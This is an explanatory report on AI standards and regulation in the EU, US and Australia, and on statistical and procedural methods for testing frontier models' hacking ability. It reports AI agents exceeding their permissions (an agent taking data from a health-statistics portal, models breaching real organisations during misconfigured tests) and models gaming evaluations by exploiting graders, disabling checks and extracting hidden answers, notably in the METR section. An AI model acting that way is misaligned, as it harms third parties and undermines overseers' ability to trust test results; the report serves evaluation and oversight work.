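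Citation can also reduce outside checking. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, a provider of a high-risk biometric system may assess its own conformity if it applies the harmonised standards. Otherwise, it must use an independent assessor called a notified body. Self-assessment may be reasonable when a standard contains a good test, but when the standard consists mostly of procedures, the regulator loses an independent assessment and gets records of those procedures instead.

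Authorities cannot yet enforce Article 17, because the European Union's Digital Omnibus, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed the duties for high-risk systems. These duties will apply from December 2027 to uses such as recruitment, credit scoring, education and border control, and from August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices, toys and lifts. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) stresses that these dates are fixed, so the duties will apply whether or not the remaining standards are ready. Systems already on the market by then will be covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards, though public authorities' systems are treated separately. A provider with an older, unchanged hiring tool may therefore owe the authority none of these records.

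### General-purpose models and the code of practice

EN 18286 and the drafts that follow it support the rules for high-risk systems. Following them creates no presumption of conformity with the separate duties on general-purpose models, which matter most for frontier AI. If our developer built a hiring tool on its model, EN 18286 would apply to the tool, and an inspector could eventually ask how the developer had tested it on job applications. The file would not show whether the model helps people break into networks.

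The AI Act allows for harmonised standards on general-purpose models, and they would carry the same presumption. However, according to European Parliament Research, the Commission had not requested any by October 2026. Article 41 lets the Commission write "common specifications" itself, which also carry a presumption, when the standards bodies refuse a request or fail to deliver. But the article as adopted in 2024 requires the Commission to have made a request first, so this fallback is also unavailable.

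The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is being used in place of harmonised standards. Independent experts drafted it, and the Commission published it in July 2025 and then endorsed it. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, the last of which is for the most capable models. Articles 53 and 55 of the AI Act let providers rely on the code to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard exists. Signing is voluntary, but a provider that doesn't sign must still meet the duties the code explains and show the Commission another adequate means of compliance. Meta refused to sign in 2025 and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, but both remained subject to the Act.

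The code's legal force thus falls somewhere between that of advice and that of a harmonised standard. A signatory has an agreed way to present its case and knows what the Commission will look for, and the Act requires the Commission to take commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine. But the Commission doesn't have to presume anything in the signatory's favour. This has some advantages for a regulator trying to learn about a new technology, because the burden of proof stays with the developer, which has the evidence. It is less useful for comparing developers, because the code gives them forms and headings to report under but leaves them much more choice of method than a test specification would.

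Duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission has had the power to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, require a provider to reduce a risk or withdraw the model, and fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Grounds for a fine include giving incomplete or misleading information and refusing access for an evaluation. So the Commission could ask our developer which version it tested for cyber risk and how many attempts it allowed, then run its own test.

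The European Commission can also hear from people other than the developer. The AI Office, the Commission department that enforces these rules, has opened a complaints tool, a whistleblower tool, and a channel for companies that build on someone else's model and suspect a violation, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*. A panel of 60 independent scientists supports the office's work. These powers don't depend on standards, but standards would make them easier to use. Without an agreed test, Commission staff must judge each developer's method separately before they can interpret the result.

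### Standards as part of EU law

In *James Elliott Construction v Irish Asphalt* (2016), the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a harmonised standard forms part of EU law, even though a private body writes it. An Irish builder had bought crushed rock for a youth centre in Dublin, and the floors cracked because the rock contained pyrite. The dispute depended partly on a European standard for such material, and the Irish Supreme Court asked whether the Court of Justice could interpret it. The court said it could, because the Commission requests such a standard, supervises it and publishes its reference, and because following it has legal effects.

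The builder's case was about a contract, and the court held that the presumption under the EU directive on construction products did not bind the Irish courts when they decided whether the rock had been fit for sale under Irish law. By analogy, a firm that followed EN 18286 would have a strong position against an AI regulator but a weaker one against a customer who sued it.

*Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know v Commission* (2024) arose when two non-profit organisations asked the Commission for copies of four harmonised standards, three on toys and one on nickel. The Commission refused, to protect the commercial interests of CEN, whose members sell the texts. The Court of Justice ruled that an overriding public interest justified disclosure, since people must be able to find out what the law requires of them and of others. It based the decision on the EU's rules on access to documents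 and did not rule on the copyright in standards. People can therefore ask the Commission for a cited standard without paying, but standards bodies do not have to post their catalogues online.

For frontier AI, free access would matter most to people outside the industry. A researcher who reads that a model "conforms" to a standard can't judge what that means without seeing the tests. The ruling came too late in the process to help with drafts, which people may still have to buy, as Germans did with EN 18286. It may also cause delays, because the Commission has good reason to examine a private text closely before citing it if citation makes the text part of EU law. Industry groups have complained that these checks became stricter and slower after the 2016 judgment.

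### The American preference for private standards

The United States has no general equivalent of the presumption of conformity, but the National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995 requires federal agencies to use technical standards from voluntary consensus bodies unless that would be impractical or illegal. An agency that writes its own standard instead has to explain why to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agencies.

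OMB Circular A-119, last revised in 2016, explains how to apply the National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act. It defines a voluntary consensus body as one that is open to interested parties, balances their interests, follows due process, offers appeals and decides by consensus. The policy covers regulation and procurement but gives agencies no new powers, so it matters only where an agency already has authority to regulate or is buying something.

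NIST passes its "zero drafts" to standards bodies instead of issuing them as finished rules, partly because a text that has been through such a body is easier for another agency to adopt. Frontier testing fits this route poorly, because the most useful methods come from NIST's own AI centre, which is part of the government, and from groups of developers that would have trouble showing a balance of interests. The Circular does not forbid agencies to use other private standards, so an agency could cite a developers' specification if it could defend the choice.

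In 2023 a US federal appeals court held that Public.Resource.Org, the organisation in the European case, could post standards that had been incorporated into law online for free, because such non-commercial publication was fair use under copyright law.

### Australia's plan and the Paris call

Australia intends to legislate directly. On 10 November 2026, its government announced binding "Australian AI Standards" for frontier AI companies and a new regulator to enforce them. These are planned legal duties, not technical standards like ISO's. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) lists six duties, which would require companies to maintain security controls, manage serious risks, allow independent evaluation of their models, notify the government of incidents rapidly, publish safety frameworks, and respond to updated standards and rules as the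 technology changes.

The plan followed from a July speech by the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, on national AI standards. Until then, Australia had relied on a Voluntary AI Safety Standard and other non-binding guidance, according to Mondaq's *Five Decisions That Will Define Australia’s AI Future*. A breach then made the case for reporting duties more concrete. An OpenAI agent took information without authorisation from a government health-statistics portal on 18 June, and the company did not tell the government until September, according to Boston 25 News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach*.

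Australia has no draft law yet, and the government has not said which models it would cover, when the duties would start or how large the penalties would be. A duty to "allow independent evaluation" leaves open what the evaluator should do. Unless the regulator names a test method, two evaluators could send it reports on the same model that it cannot reconcile. Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026) summarises the final report of a parliamentary committee, which suggests that companies training models abroad could meet the requirements through the international network of AI safety institutes. If the institutes agreed on methods, Australia would not have to build every test itself. The committee also wants to stop regulators from basing penalties on certain information that companies must report about possible unauthorised activity, while leaving them free to investigate independently.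 Companies would then have less reason to word their reports defensively.

The "Paris call for AI safety and security", signed the day before the Australian announcement, has no legal force. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reports that signatories promised to disclose the capabilities, limitations and risks of frontier models and to develop and follow common technical standards. They also agreed to work towards a public repository of non-sensitive risk assessments in a standard format, so that readers could compare models, according to Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?*. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* notes that the French presidency's announcement included no timetable or sanctions.

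The leaders of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway signed, along with ten companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Global News also lists Japan as a signatory, but Sabah's *Ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri birleşti! Yapay zekaya karşı 3 kritik hamle* (2026), which draws on the Canadian government's statement, does not. Japan's prime minister took part in the meeting and stressed that states could take different approaches to monitoring models. The American and Chinese governments, Google and Meta did not sign.

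A voluntary pledge to follow a standard might acquire some legal weight. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, so a developer that falsely advertised compliance with a common standard would risk enforcement. The signatories would first have to agree on a standard precise enough for someone to show that a company had broken it.

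## How a testing standard turns a claim about a model into a measured result

A standard that precise would have to prescribe every step of a test, from the wording of the claim to the contents of the report. Until the ISO/IEC series on testing AI is finished, the closest substitute is voluntary government guidance, and two documents matter most.

The first is NIST AI 800-2, on automated benchmark evaluations of language models. NIST released a draft on 30 January 2026 and took comments until 31 March, according to its *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. There was no sign of a final version by late November. The draft has three parts: defining objectives and selecting benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results.

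The second is *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (July 2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. It builds on the NIST draft and is aimed at outside evaluators. The network brings together government bodies from ten members, including the United States, Britain, the European Union, Japan and Kenya. The members had reached a preliminary consensus after a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, according to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026). A text that both Britain and the United States accept has some value even where it is general, because OpenAI and Anthropic have complained that the two countries' institutes test models differently.

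### What the guidance leaves out

Both documents concern tests that software can grade. The network's document covers only tests that others have already written, and it leaves out the interpretation of results. NIST's draft is broader because it also covers AI agents and the analysis of scores.

Other guidance is appearing gradually. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announces a draft on measuring "uplift", the difference a model makes to what people can do, with a comment period from 24 November 2026 to 22 February 2027. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence".) NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) describes an August draft that sets out a four-stage method for organisations to design their own assessments. This method suits a hospital choosing a product better than a regulator comparing developers.

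| What a regulator might want to know | The network's document | Other guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Does the model answer questions correctly? | Covered | NIST AI 800-2 |
| Can it carry out a long task with tools? | Left out, though many of the steps apply | NIST AI 800-2; a protocol by METR, a research organisation |
| Do its safeguards withstand attack? | Left out | The red-teaming part of ISO/IEC 42119, in development |
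| Do people achieve more with its help? | Left out | Suggestions by RAND, a think tank; NIST's November draft |
| How does it tend to behave? | Left out | None cited |
| What do the results mean? | Left out | NIST AI 800-2, on analysis and reporting |

The developer's claim that its model gives attackers no meaningful help with cyberattacks falls mostly in the rows the network left out. An evaluator would have to combine several documents, some of them drafts, and decide which to follow where they differ.

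### Stating the claim and choosing the tasks

The network asks evaluators to decide why they are testing before they define exactly what they want to measure. The developer's claim is about what people can do with the model, so an uplift study would test it most directly. An automated test measures what the model can do by itself, so the evaluator would also need an argument linking that result to the help an attacker would receive.

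The Frontier Model Forum describes two kinds of assessment that take fewer resources than a full simulated attack. In a relative assessment, the evaluator shows that the new model scores consistently lower than an older one already judged safe enough to release. This usually works for models behind the frontier, which concern a frontier regulator least. In a bottleneck assessment, experts identify a skill that most attacks need to succeed, and the evaluator tests whether the model has it. A low score is weak evidence of safety if the experts chose the wrong skill.

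Suppose our evaluator takes the second route and settles on breaking into a small company's network. The claim becomes something like "With its safeguards off and standard hacking tools available, this version of the model cannot break into test networks of that kind." A test could now show the claim to be false, though it still lacks a number.

The next step is to choose the tasks. The network recommends that evaluators survey existing benchmarks and, where possible, read some of the tasks instead of relying on the label. A benchmark that every model passes, or every model fails, can't distinguish between models. A score also needs a comparison, because ten percent may be poor or alarming depending on how skilled people do on the same tasks. If developers can train on the tasks, scores may rise without any gain in ability, so the Frontier Model Forum's *Early Best Practices for Frontier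 AI Safety Evaluations* suggests publishing some test questions and hiding the rest. In the summer of 2026, NIST began a voluntary programme that tests models on data their developers haven't seen. It warned against reading too much into the early results because the first version has few datasets and tasks, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*.

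The network also warns that automatic grading can push evaluators towards tasks that a machine can score. Software can easily check whether a model retrieved a secret file from a server, but not whether an email would fool an accountant into giving away a password, which is how many attacks begin. A benchmark made up of tasks that are easy to grade might therefore cover the technical part of an attack well and omit the deception.

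### Fixing the model, the tools and the effort

The network wants the evaluator to record the model version, the company running the model, the test code version and all relevant settings. The company matters because some providers compress a model or limit how much text it can take in, and a compressed model may perform worse than the original. The evaluator should therefore try a few tasks first and investigate if the scores differ much from published ones.

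The record should also state whether the safeguards were on. A model that refuses a hacking task scores zero, just like a model that can't do it. The difference matters to a regulator because an attacker may find a way around the refusal. The Frontier Model Forum recommends testing the complete product as well as the underlying model. For the cyberattack claim, that would mean one run with safeguards off to measure the model's ability, and another with them on to measure what a customer could get it to do.

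Elicitation is the work of bringing out what a model can do, and it's where a weak test is easiest to hide. An evaluator can reword the instructions, adjust how long the model reasons before it answers, or supply better tools. Each change can raise the score. But an evaluator who keeps adjusting until the model does well on particular tasks may only have found instructions that suit those tasks. The network therefore recommends dividing the tasks into three sets with no overlap:

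- two to five tasks for getting to know the model;
- 70–80% of the tasks for tuning the instructions and settings;
- 20–30% for the final result, which the evaluator doesn't look at until the tuning is over.

The percentages are a rule of thumb, and with a large benchmark the tuning set can be a smaller share. With a small benchmark of 100 hacking tasks, they would leave only 20 to 30 for the final test, and an evaluator would need between about 330 and 500 tasks to report on 100. If the tasks come in groups of near-copies, each group should stay within one set, or the tuning will have used tasks almost identical to those in the final test.

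The network says that scoring must always be the same, but that instructions may differ when the aim is to find out what each model can do, because wording that suits one model may suit another badly. This is sensible, but it means that a developer that spent a month on elicitation could appear to regulators to have a more dangerous model than a rival that spent an afternoon. Developers also have an incentive to spend less time, since a low score on hacking is good news for them. A standard could leave the wording free but set a minimum effort, for instance in staff days, rounds of tuning and computing budget. It could also require evaluators to record which settings they tried, which they discarded and why, as the network already recommends.

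### Why the number of attempts has to be fixed

Suppose the model breaks into a test network on 5% of single tries. If the tries are independent, the chance that 20 all fail is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, so the chance that the model succeeds at least once in 20 tries is about 64%. One evaluator could accurately report 5% and another 64% for the same model.

Evaluators call the second kind of score "pass@k", the share of tasks that the model solves at least once in *k* tries. The network asks them to choose the kind of score that fits what they want to measure and to state which one they used. For a regulator, that leaves too much freedom, because no formula converts one score into the other. The 64% was calculated as if the model had the same 5% chance on every task. A model that always solves five tasks in a hundred and never solves the rest also averages 5% on one try, but its score after 20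 tries is still 5%. Most models will be somewhere in between, and the only way to find out where is to run the extra tries.

The right number of attempts to allow in a test depends on the attack. Someone looking for a flaw in a program on their own computer can try a thousand times without anyone noticing, whereas someone inside a company's network may set off an alarm on the second attempt. The number also depends on whether the attacker can recognise a success. A hacker knows when a break-in has worked, so one good try in 20 is useful. A novice with 20 sets of instructions for making a toxin, 19 of them wrong, can't tell which to follow. For cyberattacks, a standard could reasonably require both a one-try score and a score for a stated larger number of tries, with the same limits on time and computing power for every developer. Those limits also affect the score, as AISI found when it allowed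 more computing power in its own cyber tests.

### Isolating the test environment

A test of hacking ability gives a capable model tools and an instruction to attack something. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an executive of the security company Mitiga says the test machines were connected to the live internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its evaluation partner, although the models had been told they were in an offline simulation. A security vendor and 14 other systems installed a malicious software package that one of the models had released.

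Given what the models had been told, attacking whatever they could reach may have been the way to do the task. Checking the network connection would probably have prevented this, whereas using better-behaved models might not have. The mistake also damages the evidence, because if a model leaves the test network and breaks into a real company, its score no longer describes the tasks in the protocol and nobody can repeat the run. Even a harmless connection can spoil a result, because a model may look up the answers. The network advises evaluators to switch off internet access where it isn't essential and to run agents in a sandbox, a sealed environment from which they can't affect other systems. It leaves the details of sandbox setup to other documents.

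Some of those details are in NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (October 2026), which lists technical controls as the first practice. After an incident, the organisation should also verify and strengthen containment before its agents resume work. According to the summary of the controls in National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, agents should have only the access they need, run on single-use machines, and reach only approved network addresses through a monitored gateway. Organisations should expect agents to find and exploit misconfigurations frequently.

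The Mitiga executive objects that the practices list the model, the test software, the machine and the network as places to monitor, but not the accounts and access keys through which an agent acts. His company has an interest in selling security, but the objection is a good one, because a machine that holds a working password to a cloud service is not usefully isolated. By his count, four developers disclosed roughly 30 cases of unauthorised action by agents in training or evaluation between July and October, and about half reached an outside party, so the problem goes beyond a misunderstanding at one company.

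These practices are security advice, and an evaluator could fully follow a testing method without having read them. A testing standard could make isolation a condition of a valid result. Before the run, someone would try to reach outside systems from the test machine and record what happened. The developer and the evaluator would agree in writing on who controls the connection, since Anthropic and its partner went wrong on this point. The report would list every outside address the model could reach, and a regulator could refuse a score without that list. Isolation makes the test less realistic, since real attackers have the internet. An evaluator can recover some of that realism by copying the websites and software a task needs into the sealed environment.

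### Running the test and scoring it

The network recommends small trial runs first, to catch faults before the evaluator spends much on computing. The evaluator then runs the full test several times, because a model can give different answers to the same question even at settings meant to remove randomness. It should keep complete logs, including all the model's inputs and outputs, and label each run as debugging, tuning or final.

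Those labels help a regulator because, without them, a developer could run the final test five times, report the lowest score, and describe the other four runs as debugging. Preregistration is a stronger protection. It requires the evaluator to write down the experiments and have them reviewed and approved before it gets the model. The network's glossary calls this best practice, but the steps in its main text don't include it. A standard for regulators should include it, because an inspector can compare a dated plan with the logs.

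A model can pass a break-in test without breaking in. The evaluator hides a string of characters on the target machine, and the model passes if it reports the string, but it may have found the string in a solution file that somebody forgot to delete. The network also mentions models that disable a failing check instead of fixing the fault it detects. AISI found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so an evaluator that reports none should explain how it looked. Evaluators usually have people read a sample of the logs and another AI model scan the rest, after comparing that model's judgements with human ones. The same comparison is needed when an AI model does the grading.

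Errors that lower a model's score are just as possible. The model may have misread the instructions, put a correct answer in the wrong format, or declined the task, which the software then counted as an ordinary failure. In a test of dangerous ability, these errors are worse than cheating because they make the model look safer than it is, which is a good reason to read the logs of failed attempts first.

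### How certain a score is

Suppose the model solves 60 of 100 tasks, with one try at each. Another 100 tasks of the same kind would have given a slightly different score. If the tasks are independent, the standard error is √(0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 100), or about 4.9 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either side of the score, from about 50% to 70%. (If evaluators repeated the whole exercise many times, about 95% of such intervals would contain the true rate.) The interval's width shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks, so halving it takes four times as many tasks. With the 25 or so tasks left after the three-way split of a small benchmark, a 60% score would have an interval of about 41% to 79%.

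Hacking tasks are rarely independent. Benchmark writers often produce several versions of one idea, such as the same flaw in five different programs, and a model that can exploit one version can probably exploit the others. Suppose the 100 tasks form 20 families of five, and results within a family have a correlation of 0.5. Statisticians correct for this with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (family size − 1) × correlation = 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 3

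The 100 tasks then carry about as much information as 33 independent ones. The standard error grows by √3, to about 8.5 points, and the interval widens to about 43 to 77%. If a regulator had set a limit of 50%, the first calculation would put the model just over it, while the second would not show whether the model was over or under, although the score is 60 in both. A standard that requires "a confidence interval" without saying how to treat related tasks would let the evaluator choose either calculation.

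The usual formula for standard error doesn't work when a test finds no failures. Suppose the developer argues that its safeguards stop attackers, and testers send 300 hacking requests without getting help once. The formula gives a standard error of zero, which is wrong. Testers can instead calculate the highest failure rate, *p*, that would still leave a reasonable chance, say 5%, of seeing no failures in 300 trials. Solving (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05 gives a rate of about 1%. Three divided by the number of trials gives approximately the same result.

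A bound of one percent would still allow 10,000 failures in a million such requests. To lower the bound to one in 100,000, the testers would need about 300,000 trials without a failure. Even then, the bound holds only if the test requests are a fair sample of what attackers will send, and attackers look for the requests that work. The calculation is therefore most useful for showing how little a short test without failures can establish, and it can't show that a safeguard is good enough.

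### Performance on a benchmark and beyond it

NIST's AI 800-3, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), distinguishes two things that "the model scored 60%" can mean. *Benchmark accuracy* is performance on the particular questions in the benchmark, and *generalised accuracy* is performance on all the questions of the same kind that might have been included. With a fixed set of 100 tasks, uncertainty about benchmark accuracy comes from the model's inconsistency between tries. Uncertainty about generalised accuracy also comes from which tasks the writers happened to choose. A regulator will nearly always want generalised accuracy, because attackers won't limit themselves to the tasks in the benchmark. The intervals calculated above for 60 out of 100 are for generalised accuracy.

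NIST reports that some pairs of models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy, so the choice between these measures can change a conclusion. In such a case, one model did better on this test, but the evidence doesn't show that it would do better on a similar one.

Keller and colleagues recommend analysing results with a *generalised linear mixed model*, a statistical method common in other fields but rare in AI evaluation. In its simplest form, it gives each AI model an ability and each question a difficulty, and assumes that

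log(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)) = ability − difficulty

where *p* is the chance of a correct answer. When ability equals difficulty, the chance is 50%. When ability is one unit higher, it is about 73%. The method is "mixed" because it estimates each AI model's ability as a fixed quantity but treats the questions' difficulties as random draws from a larger population, and that larger population is what generalised accuracy refers to. Averaging the scores treats all questions alike, whereas this method also uses the pattern of which models failed which questions.

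The team tested it with simulated data and with 22 frontier models' results on three well-known question-and-answer benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning) and Global-MMLU Lite (general knowledge in several languages). The method's accuracy estimates were much the same as those from simpler methods, and its intervals for generalised accuracy were often narrower. A plain average with the usual standard error also gave valid intervals for generalised accuracy, but its intervals for benchmark accuracy were too wide.

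The narrower intervals depend on extra assumptions, though the method offers some ways to check them. For regulators, its estimates of difficulty may be more useful than the added precision. On GPQA-Diamond, the question writers' difficulty ratings were only weakly related to how hard the AI models found the questions. NIST suggests that people and models may find different questions difficult, or that the writers' labels may be wrong even for people. This result may not apply to hacking, because the three benchmarks contain questions to answer and no networks to break into. If it does, a rule that counts a model as dangerous once it solves tasks labelled "expert" would depend on labels that are a poor guide to what models find difficult. An evaluator using the method on our 100 hacking tasks would also have to add a term for the 20 families to avoid repeating the mistake of treating related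 tasks as independent.

The method can also separate differences between questions from inconsistency on the same question. The tested models averaged roughly 83% on two tasks in BIG-Bench Hard, one made up of word problems about simple tables and the other of judging whether a logical argument is valid. Models tended to get a given table question consistently right or consistently wrong, but they were more likely to answer the same argument question differently from one run to the next. Separating the two would help to show whether a 5% score on hacking tasks is likely to stay near 5% after 20 tries or climb towards 64%.

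### Consistency from one run to the next

Inconsistency is a bigger problem when a model acts than when it answers questions. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) argues that accuracy alone is an incomplete measure of an AI agent. The researchers tested 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in more than 500 benchmark runs, repeating each task so that it was run five times. They measured consistency, robustness to changed conditions, the agent's ability to predict its own failures, and the harm those failures caused.

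They found that the same agent often produced different outcomes on the same task under identical conditions. Agents often coped well with technical faults, such as an unresponsive service, but could fail when someone reworded a request without changing its meaning. Between early 2024 and late 2025, accuracy rose steadily, while overall reliability improved only marginally. The researchers call their findings preliminary and used a limited set of benchmarks. Faults in a benchmark also affected some measures. If the answer key is wrong, an agent that is confident and right looks overconfident. When the team removed tasks with known grading errors, predictability scores improved for almost every agent.

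NIST's draft treats the number of runs mainly as a tradeoff between cost and certainty. The Princeton University researchers want repeated runs to be a basic requirement of the protocol, and want evaluators to report how results on each task vary between runs. They reason that a company relying on an agent can work around its failures if they always occur on the same tasks, but not if they occur on different tasks each day.

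Regulators should not take low reliability as reassurance about misuse, because an attacker who can easily retry needs only one success. An agent too unreliable for customer service may still be useful to that attacker. Five runs per task are also too few to test for dangerous abilities. If a model has a 5% chance of success on a task, all five runs will fail about 77% of the time, and the model will appear unable to do the task. A standard should require repeated runs both for measuring reliability and for detecting dangerous abilities, but the second needs more runs.

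### What goes into the report

The third part of NIST's draft covers reporting. As the Princeton University comment describes it, evaluators should share the details of the test, consider giving results for individual tasks as well as totals, and limit their claims to what the evidence supports. The draft lists releasing transcripts, the full record of what a model did, as an emerging practice. Parts of a hacking test's transcripts would help attackers, so the evaluator might give the transcripts to the regulator and publish only a summary.

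If our developer's evaluator had followed all these steps, the report might read: "With safeguards off, this version of the model solved 60 of 100 network break-in tasks on one try, and 78 within 20 tries. Allowing for related tasks, the 95% interval for the one-try score is 43 to 77%. The model had the listed tools and no outside connection. We spent ten staff days on elicitation, using separate tasks. We did not test deceptive emails, or whether people do better with the model than without it."

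A regulator could check every sentence of that report against the logs, or ask another evaluator to repeat the test. The report contradicts the narrower claim that the model can't break into networks of this kind. It doesn't settle the original claim about meaningful help, because the model achieved the 60% working alone and the evaluator never compared how people did with and without it.

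## What standardised tests cannot show

A second evaluator who repeated those 100 break-in tasks under the same protocol would probably get a score close to 60. The main purpose of a common method is to produce this agreement, which helps regulators. But both evaluators could still be wrong about the risk, because the tasks may not resemble real attacks or attackers may use the model in ways that neither evaluator tried.

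### What a common method settles

The ARC-AGI-3 benchmark puts a model into small game-like worlds without instructions. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the standard set-up, which erases the model's reasoning after every move so that models from different companies face the same conditions. It scored 99.9% in a set-up that let it keep that reasoning. The model was the same in both runs, as Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* points out.

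Requiring everyone to use the standard set-up would remove this disagreement, but it wouldn't show which set-up gives a regulator more information about risk. The standard one is fairer for comparing companies, but an attacker would let the model keep its memory, so the higher score may be closer to what an attacker would get.

| Source of uncertainty | What a common method does about it |
|---|---|
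| Chance variation between runs and between samples of tasks | Reduces it and shows how much is left |
| Different tools, time limits or numbers of attempts | Removes the differences between evaluators |
| Different scoring of the same behaviour | Removes the differences, though the chosen rule may be a poor one |
| Whether the tasks measure the risk | Nothing, unless someone also checks the tasks |
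| Attacks that resemble none of the tasks | Nothing |
| Who will use the model, for what, and against what defences | Nothing |

Princeton University researchers who commented on NIST's draft point out that an AI agent that gets 90% of its tasks right may be good enough when a person checks its work but inadequate when it acts alone. They also note that an accuracy score counts a reply in the wrong format and a deleted company database as one failure each. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, an account of its first year of testing, acknowledges that the risk of misuse is hard to assess by testing an AI system alone, because factors outside the system also influence it. The harm done by a model used for hacking depends partly on how quickly the targets repair their software.

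### One model and three time horizons

METR, a research organisation, measures an AI model's "time horizon", which is the length of task the model completes half the time. It gives the model more than 100 coding tasks (Transformer, *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*) and measures each task's length by how long people take to complete it. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it could not settle on a single time horizon, because the model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same agent software.

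METR uses "cheating" to mean exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, the model's trial submissions included code that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The time horizon depended on how METR treated such attempts.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
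|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | None given |

At 40 hours a week, 270 hours is nearly seven weeks of work, and 11,400 hours is more than five years.

METR usually counts an attempt in which the model cheated as a failure. This rule shows how much honest work a customer can expect, but nobody knows whether the model could have done the task without cheating. It also hides information from a regulator interested in hacking, because breaking into the grading software is itself a small piece of hacking. Counting the attempts as successes credits the model with a long piece of work when it may only have found the answer. Discarding them left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that reveal most about the model's limit, which is why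 the interval is so wide.

A standard should choose one of these rules, since a developer could otherwise pick the most flattering one. But METR considers none of the three figures robust, and choosing one for a standard would not make it so. Testers might get a more robust figure by closing the loopholes and running the tasks again, though a model this inclined to cheat might find other loopholes. METR also believes that the wording of the instructions can influence how often a model cheats. If so, a standard that fixed the wording would give a cheating rate for that wording only.

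METR still concluded that the model was not far beyond the best existing ones and could not fully automate AI research. It based this on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. The conclusion may well be right, but some of the evidence came from the developer, and the standardised test contributed little.

### Whether the test measures the risk

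A test can measure the wrong thing even if the testers have closed every loophole. *Construct validity* is the degree to which a test measures the property it is meant to measure. The idea comes from psychology, where researchers wanted to test for properties, such as personality, that nobody can observe directly. A model's "hacking ability" cannot be observed directly either. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) contrasts such abilities with a person's height, which anyone can measure with a ruler.

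Psychologists check construct validity in several ways. *Content validity* is whether a test covers everything it is meant to measure. A hacking benchmark without deceptive emails, for example, leaves out a common way of starting an attack. *Ecological validity* is whether the test conditions are realistic, for example whether the test network has staff who notice an intruder. *Predictive validity* is whether scores predict later outcomes, such as whether models with high scores are used more often in real attacks.

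Two further checks use the scores themselves. In the simplest statistical model, a benchmark score has a part that reflects an underlying ability and a part peculiar to that benchmark:

score = (weight × ability) + error

If several hacking benchmarks give a large weight to the same ability, models that do well on one should do well on the others (*convergent validity*). The benchmarks should also agree more closely with each other than with, say, a test of medical knowledge (*discriminant validity*). If they don't, they may only show how capable a model is in general. Even benchmarks that pass both checks could all leave out the same part of an attack, so somebody still has to argue that what they have in common is what attackers need.

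*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) reviewed benchmarks from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing to find out how well their designers deal with these problems. A keyword search reduced 46,114 articles published between 2018 and 2024 to 2,189, and screening by a language model reduced these to 522. Human reviewers kept the 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one. A team of 29 experts recorded what each benchmark was supposed to measure, where its tasks came from, how it scored answers, and what its designers claimed for it.

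Most of the articles (78.2%) defined what they were measuring, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested, such as that of "harmlessness". Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. In 12.3% of cases the designers relied entirely on whatever datasets were easy to get, and in another 27.0% they did so in part. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Just over half (53.4%) offered any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to.

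Convenient tasks can mislead in ways that are hard to notice. Bean and colleagues give the example of a mathematics exam that people sit without calculators. The questions use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a model's score is weak evidence of how it handles larger numbers. Many hacking exercises have a similar weakness, because somebody has planted a flaw for the model to find, whereas a real attacker doesn't know whether there is one.

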